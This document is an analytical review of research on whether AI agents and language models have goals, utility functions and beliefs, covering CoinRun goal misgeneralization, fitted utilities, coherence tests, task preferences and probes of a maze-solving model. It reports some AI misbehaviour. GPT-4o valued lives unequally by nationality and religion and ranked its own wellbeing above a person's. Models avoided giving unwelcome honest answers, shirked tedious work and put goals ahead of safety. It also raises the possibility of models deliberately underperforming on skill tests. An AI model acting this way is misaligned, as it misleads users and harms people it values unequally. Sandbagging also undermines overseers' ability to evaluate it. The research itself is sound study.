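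One agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When keys were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

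Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures in CoinRun. This encouraging result fits Amin and Singh's finding that a few well-chosen environments can reveal a lot about an agent's goals. But the experimenters knew which two goals they needed to separate, whereas developers of a language model would first have to think of the relevant distinction.

The CoinRun agent also complicates reading a goal from a system's internals. Its *actor*, which chooses actions, had learned to value moving right, but its *critic*, which predicts future reward during training, had learned to value a particular location. Someone who looked only at the critic would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

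The reward function may itself poorly describe what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. A designer who rewarded collecting keys because keys open chests would build the third agent's mistake into the reward.

### Being wrong about one's own values

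The person who takes the cake may not know what she values either. The agent in Wentworth's account chooses whatever it estimates has the highest expected utility, and may never learn the true utility. Wentworth and David Lorell have extended this account so that people learn about their own values and can be wrong about them. They treat the brain's reward signals as evidence about a person's values, much as what she sees is evidence about the world.

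Someone may be certain that she wants to be a doctor, train for years and then find the work unrewarding. She would probably say she had been wrong about what she wanted, not that her values had changed. Treating reward as evidence about values also explains why people refuse drugs that they expect to feel wonderful. A drug that triggers reward directly would feel good whatever a person valued, so the pleasure is poor evidence that the drug is worth taking.

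A fourth possible explanation for her choosing cake is that she plans well but is mistaken about how much she values it. If she later switches to fruit, we can't tell from her behaviour whether her values changed or her estimate of them improved. An assistant that had learned from her earlier choices would need to know which happened, because if her estimate improved, those choices were mistakes from the start.

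It is hard to say what makes a person's estimate of utility wrong. If she hopes that her missing friend is happy, there is a fact about the friend that she could be wrong about. But if she values the happiness of ghosts, Wentworth doubts that there is any true utility for her estimate to match.

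## Utility functions fitted to language models

A person's behaviour doesn't settle what she values, but researchers can ask the narrower question of whether a language model's choices are consistent enough for a utility function to summarize them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that large models' choices are consistent enough, and that larger models are more consistent than smaller ones. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models.

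That conclusion combines three claims: that a model's stated choices fit a utility function, that the function extends to outcomes not used to fit it, and that it governs what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Later tests strongly support the first claim, partially support the second, and give little support to the third, which is the most important for safety.

### Forced choices and random utilities

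Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two descriptions at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They told the models to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and repeated it with the options reversed. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

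A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which an ordinary utility function can't represent. A *random-utility model* can, because it treats an outcome's utility as varying from one occasion to the next. In the version Mazeika and colleagues used, the utility of an outcome *x* has a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and standard deviation σ(*x*), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment:

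P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose two outcomes' mean utilities differ by 1 and each utility has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their utilities then has a standard deviation of √2, so the model picks the outcome with the higher mean with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76%. If the means differ by 2, the probability rises to about 92%.

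Von Neumann and Morgenstern get the scale of a utility function from gambles, but here it comes from how often the model changes its answer. A large gap in utility between two options therefore shows that the model reliably picks one over the other. This doesn't necessarily mean it cares a lot about the difference, as with the patient's desserts and medicines.

With this format, a model also can't answer that it has no preference. In close comparisons, some models answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to answer, rather than as a response only to the letter. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Averaging over the two orders turns "always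 A" into a 50–50 preference, which made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

This is a good reply to the objection that the answers mean nothing. But one of Thornley's preferential gaps could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing a small addition to the $3,000, and the three sums in the example are too far apart for that.

### How well the utilities fit

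As models grew, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and cycles among three outcomes, like the one in the money pump, became rarer. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples produced a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed strongly correlated across these changes.

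A model can rank outcomes consistently without maximizing expected utility, so the researchers also offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes, and the two were closer in larger models. This was true even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning.

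In another test, larger models valued situations according to where they were likely to lead. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting points could lead to a good or bad ending. For example, the good ending might have a 70% chance from one starting point and a 20% chance from the other. The utilities of the starting points matched these chances more closely in larger models. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as a lower chance of promotion after hard work.

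### The values they reported

The most striking results concern trade-offs between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people of each kind:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

They then calculated how many lives from one group had the same utility as a given number from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

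These ratios are less reliable than the rankings behind them. If two groups have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. Suppose the difference in *b* is 0.5. With standard deviations of 1, the model then picks one group over an equal number of the other only 64% of the time. The exchange rate is 1.6 to 1 if *a* is 1, but 12 to 1 if *a* is 0.2. An extreme rate can therefore come from a model that barely responds to the number of lives, rather than one that strongly favours a nationality, though either trait would be bad in a system that allocates medical aid.

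Other findings were mixed for safety. Larger models assigned lower utility to outcomes where an AI gains power by coercion. They also assigned lower utility to futures where their own preferences had been reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. Mazeika and colleagues say the second result doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values.

The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models grew, probably because developers train them on overlapping text. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the utilities are more than training-data bias, because a utility function has far more structure than a simple bias and a system can maximize it. The Center for AI Safety, where most of them work, likewise argued in the AI Safety Newsletter issue *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* that the results challenge the view that a model's outputs merely reflect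 such biases. Even a goal copied from the internet could do as much harm as any other if the model acted on it.

### Outcomes nobody used in the fitting

In most of these tests, the held-out choices were new pairings of outcomes that the model had already compared with others. For example, if a model has compared a kayak with a horse and a horse with a parrot, its fitted utilities predict how it will compare the kayak with the parrot. They give no prediction for a new outcome, such as a better kayak, until the model has been asked to compare it with something.

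In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested such cases. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, for example by making a recession deeper or milder. They had GPT-5.5 check that each resulting seven-step ladder ran from worst to best, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders. They then compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

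If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the alternative. As one climbs the ladder, the share of comparisons that the ladder's outcome wins should therefore never fall. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass the test, but if the fifth rate is 48% instead of 65%, the whole ladder fails against that alternative. Each model faced 3,000 such tests. These are the pass rates for the models that Ajayi and colleagues ran both with and without written reasoning before the answer:

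| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't come from scale. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

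When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they did pick the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model might prefer the milder recession to the deeper one, and the deeper one to some third outcome, yet pick the third outcome over the milder recession.

A ladder pass rate of 59.5% can be consistent with a cycle rate below 1%. Most outcomes in a random triple are far apart, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together, and a single dip anywhere fails the whole ladder. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a chance of about 8% per step would bring the pass rate down to 59.5%. Some neighbouring steps may also be too similar for a model to tell apart, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge.

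Another weakness of the test is that a model can pass with a flat win rate. A model that always picks the ladder's outcome, or never does, can't show a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its win rates rose significantly with the steps in only 58.0% of tests. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning passed far fewer tests, but its win rates rose significantly in 86.1% of them overall. Some models therefore rank higher partly because they don't respond to the improvements. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.4-Mini beat GPT-5.4, since with reasoning, Mini also showed a significant rise in more tests (70.0% against 66.3%).

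Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simpler statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the language model picked the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the fitted model assigned the higher probability of that choice to the first trial 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. So preferences extend to new outcomes in their general direction, but not reliably enough to give the exact order of similar outcomes, as a single well-defined utility function would.

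They also found that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree, and best on life and species. They suggest the models are reproducing contradictions in their training text, but this is little more than a guess, because the three categories contain only one, three and four ladders.

### Judging a person's preferences

People also use language models to estimate what someone else would want. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, Cornell University, 2026) studies this use. It tests whether the amounts add up, which rankings leave out, though its results are not about the models' own preferences.

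In one study, six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, received a description of what a traveller or tenant cares about. In some questions, they estimated the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In others, they saw two items with listed prices and estimated how much one price would have to change to make the items equally attractive. Suppose a model's estimates of the most a traveller would pay are $200 for room A and $150 for room B. If A costs $120 and B costs $100, A leaves the traveller $80 better off and B $50, so B's price would have to fall by $30. If the model's answer is $50 instead, no single set of values fits all its answers.

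Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation can't explain much of the disagreement. They divided the questions into nine groups and found the dollar values that best fit all the answers in each group. No model was consistent across all nine groups. Five models failed in every group, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The typical remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. This comparison is rough because the hotel questions had a different design.

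In 2–13% of the paired comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. An assistant that books rooms could choose differently depending on how its software phrases the question. People also give inconsistent answers about prices, but the study had no human subjects, so it's unclear whether the models are less consistent. The results show that a model can rank options sensibly and still have no stable exchange rate between them. This is another reason for caution about ratios such as ten lives to one.

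### Whether the utilities govern action

To see whether models use their utilities outside forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance with many paintings to choose from, but the answers are still stated preferences.

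Mazeika and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new forced choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, the rate at which it gave its highest-utility answer fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They consider this mostly preserved, but it means the trained model's utilities predicted fewer than a third of its open answers.

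In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works better for something it prefers. They first fitted utilities to seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and no result was below 0.889.

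The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on computer failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each task was part of a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which version of the prompt each came from.

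The work done for the favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. The models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives than when the competition had no stated prize.

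The judges could detect differences in quality. Responses to prompts that urged the model to do its best won 76.8% of comparisons with responses to the same prompts without the urging. Responses from a model called "world-class" won 61.2% against those from a model called "skilled". Responses written when success would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% against those with no cause attached, even after the researchers removed refusals. So the models had room to improve, and a consequence could change what they wrote.

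Most people would take more care over a translation if a thousand lives depended on it, so Zhou and Ackerman's result counts against treating the fitted utilities as general motives, at least in the models they could afford to test, which did not include the strongest. A defender of the utilities could reply that a human translator who prefers one charity to another might work equally hard for both, and that a company would want its model to do so. The utilities might still show up when a model chooses between courses of action. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this, since models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

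*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits models' preferences to their answers to questions and uses them, with mixed success, to predict the last round of economic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

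### Choosing a task and then doing it

The best evidence that models act on preferences comes from studying which tasks they choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026) gave 20 models from ten companies a choice between two tasks and had them carry out the one they picked. The researchers used a random-utility model much like the one in the 2025 study, with an extra term to account for language models that favour whichever option comes first.

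In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Many models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when the amount of text to write was the same. More capable models generally showed a larger difference. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between this difference and capability was 0.83.

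In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a tendency Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would pick it only about 14% of the time over an otherwise equal question without it. Almost all the models also favoured what the researchers call leisure questions, which ask for the sort of reflective writing models produce when they can write anything. A language model wrote those questions, while people wrote most of the others. The models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have favoured the leisure questions partly for their prose.

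Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences emerged without developers intending them. That is plausible for the dislike of tedious work, since companies have good reason to train it away. But the researchers couldn't check where the dislike came from, because they had no access to models from before the final stages of training.

The results of Wang and colleagues also support those of Mazeika and colleagues on scale. In choices between questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The trend weakened but remained after the researchers excluded models strongly biased towards one position. In choices between professional tasks, such as those of accountants or estate agents, no clear trend remained after the same exclusion. Wang and colleagues also cite Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found only moderate consistency in models' revealed preferences.

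If a model is allowed to choose its own work, its preferences will therefore probably influence the choice. This matters for a system that divides a large job into parts and decides which to do thoroughly. But these preferences were measured by letting the model choose between tasks, and they concern what it spends its time on. A utility function fitted to comparisons of kayaks, elections and asteroid strikes describes a different kind of preference, and there is still little evidence that models act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

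## Beliefs and goals measured inside a language-model agent

Most behavioural measures of agency don't separate effort from ability, so an unskilled agent that tries hard can score the same as a skilled one that makes little effort. To find out how hard a model tries, researchers have to know how well it could do. For example, a model that translates no better when told that a thousand lives depend on it may not be trying very hard in either case.

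Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They compare a model's performance with that of an agent that acts at random, and with the best that a model of the same ability could do:

GD = (actual − random) / (best for its ability − random)

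Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Two random blocks average 15 cm, and a model that measures blocks as well as this one can should average 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it should achieve, or 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures less accurately, and so should average only 16 cm, scores 1 if its towers do average 16 cm. A weak chess program also scores 1 if it always plays the best move it can find, as does a working thermostat. A falling stone has no score because it can do only one thing, so its random, achievable and actual performance are all equal and the formula gives 0/0.

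Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, in a text-based world of three to five blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. In one task they had to build the tallest two-block tower, and in another they knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task added stacking the blocks, with random slips and distracting passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these. The researchers estimated what each model could do by testing its skills one at a time and simulating a builder who used them fully.

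Most models performed below their own abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to matching theirs. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap between performance and ability. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation, so longer conversations weren't the main cause of the gap.

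A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained it to answer briefly, which competes with the aim of measuring carefully. The score is also accurate only if the model does its best in the separate skill tests. A model that deliberately did badly on them would appear less able, and so more goal-directed, than it really was.

Other agents seem to pursue their goals too persistently. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested models that operate computers and found that they put the goal ahead of feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of cases on average. This is compatible with the block results, since a model that skips a second measurement and one that ignores a sign of danger both continue without checking enough.

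### A model in a maze

An agent can also fail because of a false belief, as when a courier trying hard to arrive on time drives to a bridge without knowing it is closed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both the moves and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published.

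The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. Its task was to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six wall densities ranging from open floor to a full maze. The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the model ten times on each grid. They counted a move as accurate if it lay on a shortest route. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in full mazes.

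Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no statistically significant difference in any measure of performance. They conclude that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of a grid. But the test may be weaker than it looks. If the original grids were equally likely to face either way, even a model with a strong habit of moving right would pass, because the habit would help on half the grids and hurt on the other half.

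The model was somewhat biased towards keys, even when they were useless. When it had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones headed towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. An indifferent agent would do so about half the time.

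Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The result resembles the behavior of the game-playing agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open. A simpler possibility is that the attraction to keys came from the prompt, which explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. Repeating the doorless runs without those instructions would help show which explanation is right.

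### Reading the map and the plan

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations carry information about that fact. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, while a non-linear probe can combine them in more complicated ways.

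Arghal and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and trained probes to identify the contents of every square. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly and a non-linear probe 75.7%. The probe often marked several squares near the true position as the agent or the goal, and it was poor at finding walls. But its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

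The researchers then checked whether each wrong move would have been right if the decoded map were accurate. This was the case for 57.9% of the model's mistakes, averaged over grid sizes, so they attribute many failures to a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. That is plausible, but some of the agreement must be due to chance. On open floor, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would look correct even on a map with the goal in the wrong place. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid (86.9% optimal) better than the decoded one (82.5%), which suggests that the probe misses some of the model's information about the grid.

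Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. Using activations from before the model reasoned, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five right 0.1% of the time, though guesses that took into account that routes often continue straight would do better. After reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but it did worse on sequences of five or more. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to replace information about the whole grid with information about the next move.

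*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises caution when only a non-linear probe succeeds, as with the map, because the probe may be computing the fact itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well, its success is weak evidence about the model. The plan probe passed a related check. If it were solving the maze itself, a larger probe would be expected to do better, but making it larger didn't consistently improve it.

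The model may not use information even when its activations contain it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on two grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer changed the move, but only when done at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Overwriting every layer at the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show where the model stores its map.

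### Not knowing and not acting

A model can also work out what to do and then not do it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma 2 27B choose among buttons with unknown payoffs, using a standard formula that balances trying new buttons against repeating good ones. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

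Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured both kinds of failure in GPT-OSS-20B, on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. Probes supplied a belief *q*, which gives a probability to each state *s*: where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Inverse reinforcement learning supplied the value that the model seems to place on each state, judging from its moves. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the value of the state that action *a* leads to from *s*, and let E_*q* be the average over states, weighted by the belief. The expected loss from the model's actual move *a* is

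Δ = E_*q*[max_*b* Q(*s*, *b*)] − E_*q*[Q(*s*, *a*)]

where *b* ranges over all available moves. This splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = max_*b* E_*q*[Q(*s*, *b*)] − E_*q*[Q(*s*, *a*)]

I = E_*q*[max_*b* Q(*s*, *b*)] − max_*b* E_*q*[Q(*s*, *b*)]

R is the *belief-action gap*, the loss from not choosing the best move given the belief. I is the value of knowing the true state before choosing.

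Suppose the courier hasn't seen the sign and thinks the bridge is 55% likely to be open, but takes it anyway. Her expected utility is −23.5, compared with −20 for the road, so her belief-action gap is 3.5 minutes. She could have avoided this expected loss without learning anything new. If she had known whether the bridge was open, she would have taken it only when it was, for an expected utility of −14.5. The value of knowing is another 5.5 minutes, so her total expected loss is 9 minutes.

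Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions. For the figures before reasoning, they made the model answer immediately.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to those implied by its decoded belief, even though that belief became less certain. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning doesn't help simply by giving the model a more precise idea of where it is.

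There are two reasons to doubt the size of this effect. First, the probe identified the agent's exact square in new states 34.8% of the time before reasoning but only 13.1% after, and the model may still encode the position somewhere the probe doesn't read. Second, a belief spread over many possible positions tends to shrink R automatically, because averaging over those positions makes all four moves look about equally good, so no choice can lose much.

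The values are even less reliable. The researchers fitted one set to the moves before reasoning and another to the moves after it. In new states, the first set predicted 29.2% of moves and the second 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Because the values are fitted to the moves, a better fit after reasoning would by itself narrow the gap. In states that the probes hadn't trained on, the total expected loss fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

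Some of the evidence doesn't depend on fitted values. In three cases, the model chose a move even though it correctly answered that a wall blocked that direction. Okcu and colleagues also asked about adjacent walls, the key and the door while the model was reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed only 14 of those times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all its answers stayed correct, so misreading its surroundings doesn't explain those changes. But a model can know about every adjacent wall and still misjudge which route through the maze is shorter, so many of these errors may be failures of planning rather than failures to act on a known answer.

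### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In a typical decision, its preference stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something similar in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They could decode the final answer from activations long before a monitor could infer it from the written reasoning, particularly on easy factual questions.

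The written reasoning still affects the choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model one grid and the reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. Adding one sentence asserting that its second choice was correct often changed its choice. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice 9.6% of the time.

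Changing activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a non-linear probe could predict how decided the model was. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction did. Replacing the whole stretch's activations at one layer with those from another decision produced the intended move 20.8% of the time at the best layer.

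The comparison somewhat favours the added sentence over the activation edit. The sentence names a move and claims that it is correct, and every layer can process it. An edit at one layer leaves the grid and the earlier reasoning in place, so the model can recover the original answer. The probe also measured how decided the model was, not which move it favoured or where it thought it was. The experiment therefore shows that a good probe doesn't necessarily let us control the model, but it doesn't test whether the decoded beliefs about position guide its moves.

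### How far the description holds

Describing a model in terms of beliefs and goals helps developers sort its errors. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the fix depends on whether it misidentified the file or knew which file it was and deleted it anyway. Neither study shows that GPT-OSS-20B contains separate parts for beliefs and goals. To show that, researchers would have to change the model's belief about where the key is and see it walk to the new place, then change its goal and see its map stay the same.

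Measuring beliefs inside a model is possible in principle. Arghal and colleagues recount that Li and colleagues (2023) found a representation of the board inside a model trained on moves in the game Othello, and that this representation affected the moves it predicted. Measuring goals is harder, because researchers can check a decoded map against the real grid but can check a fitted value only against the behaviour it came from. In both grid studies the prompt also supplied the goal, so the results give little evidence of what a model would pursue without one.

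A probe can be useful as a safety alarm even if nobody knows whether the model uses the information the probe detects, because an alarm only has to go off at the right time. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that distinguished almost perfectly between ordinary inputs and those that triggered a model's hidden harmful behaviour. But they warn against relying on probes alone to judge whether a model is safe, since a probe can miss something that is there.

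The grid results come from one small model that could see the whole grid and mostly ran at low reasoning effort. Beliefs matter more when part of the world is hidden. Arghal and colleagues also tested the model with the unexplored parts of the grid hidden, but it kept retracing its steps, walking into walls and heading for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability or weren't pursuing the goal.
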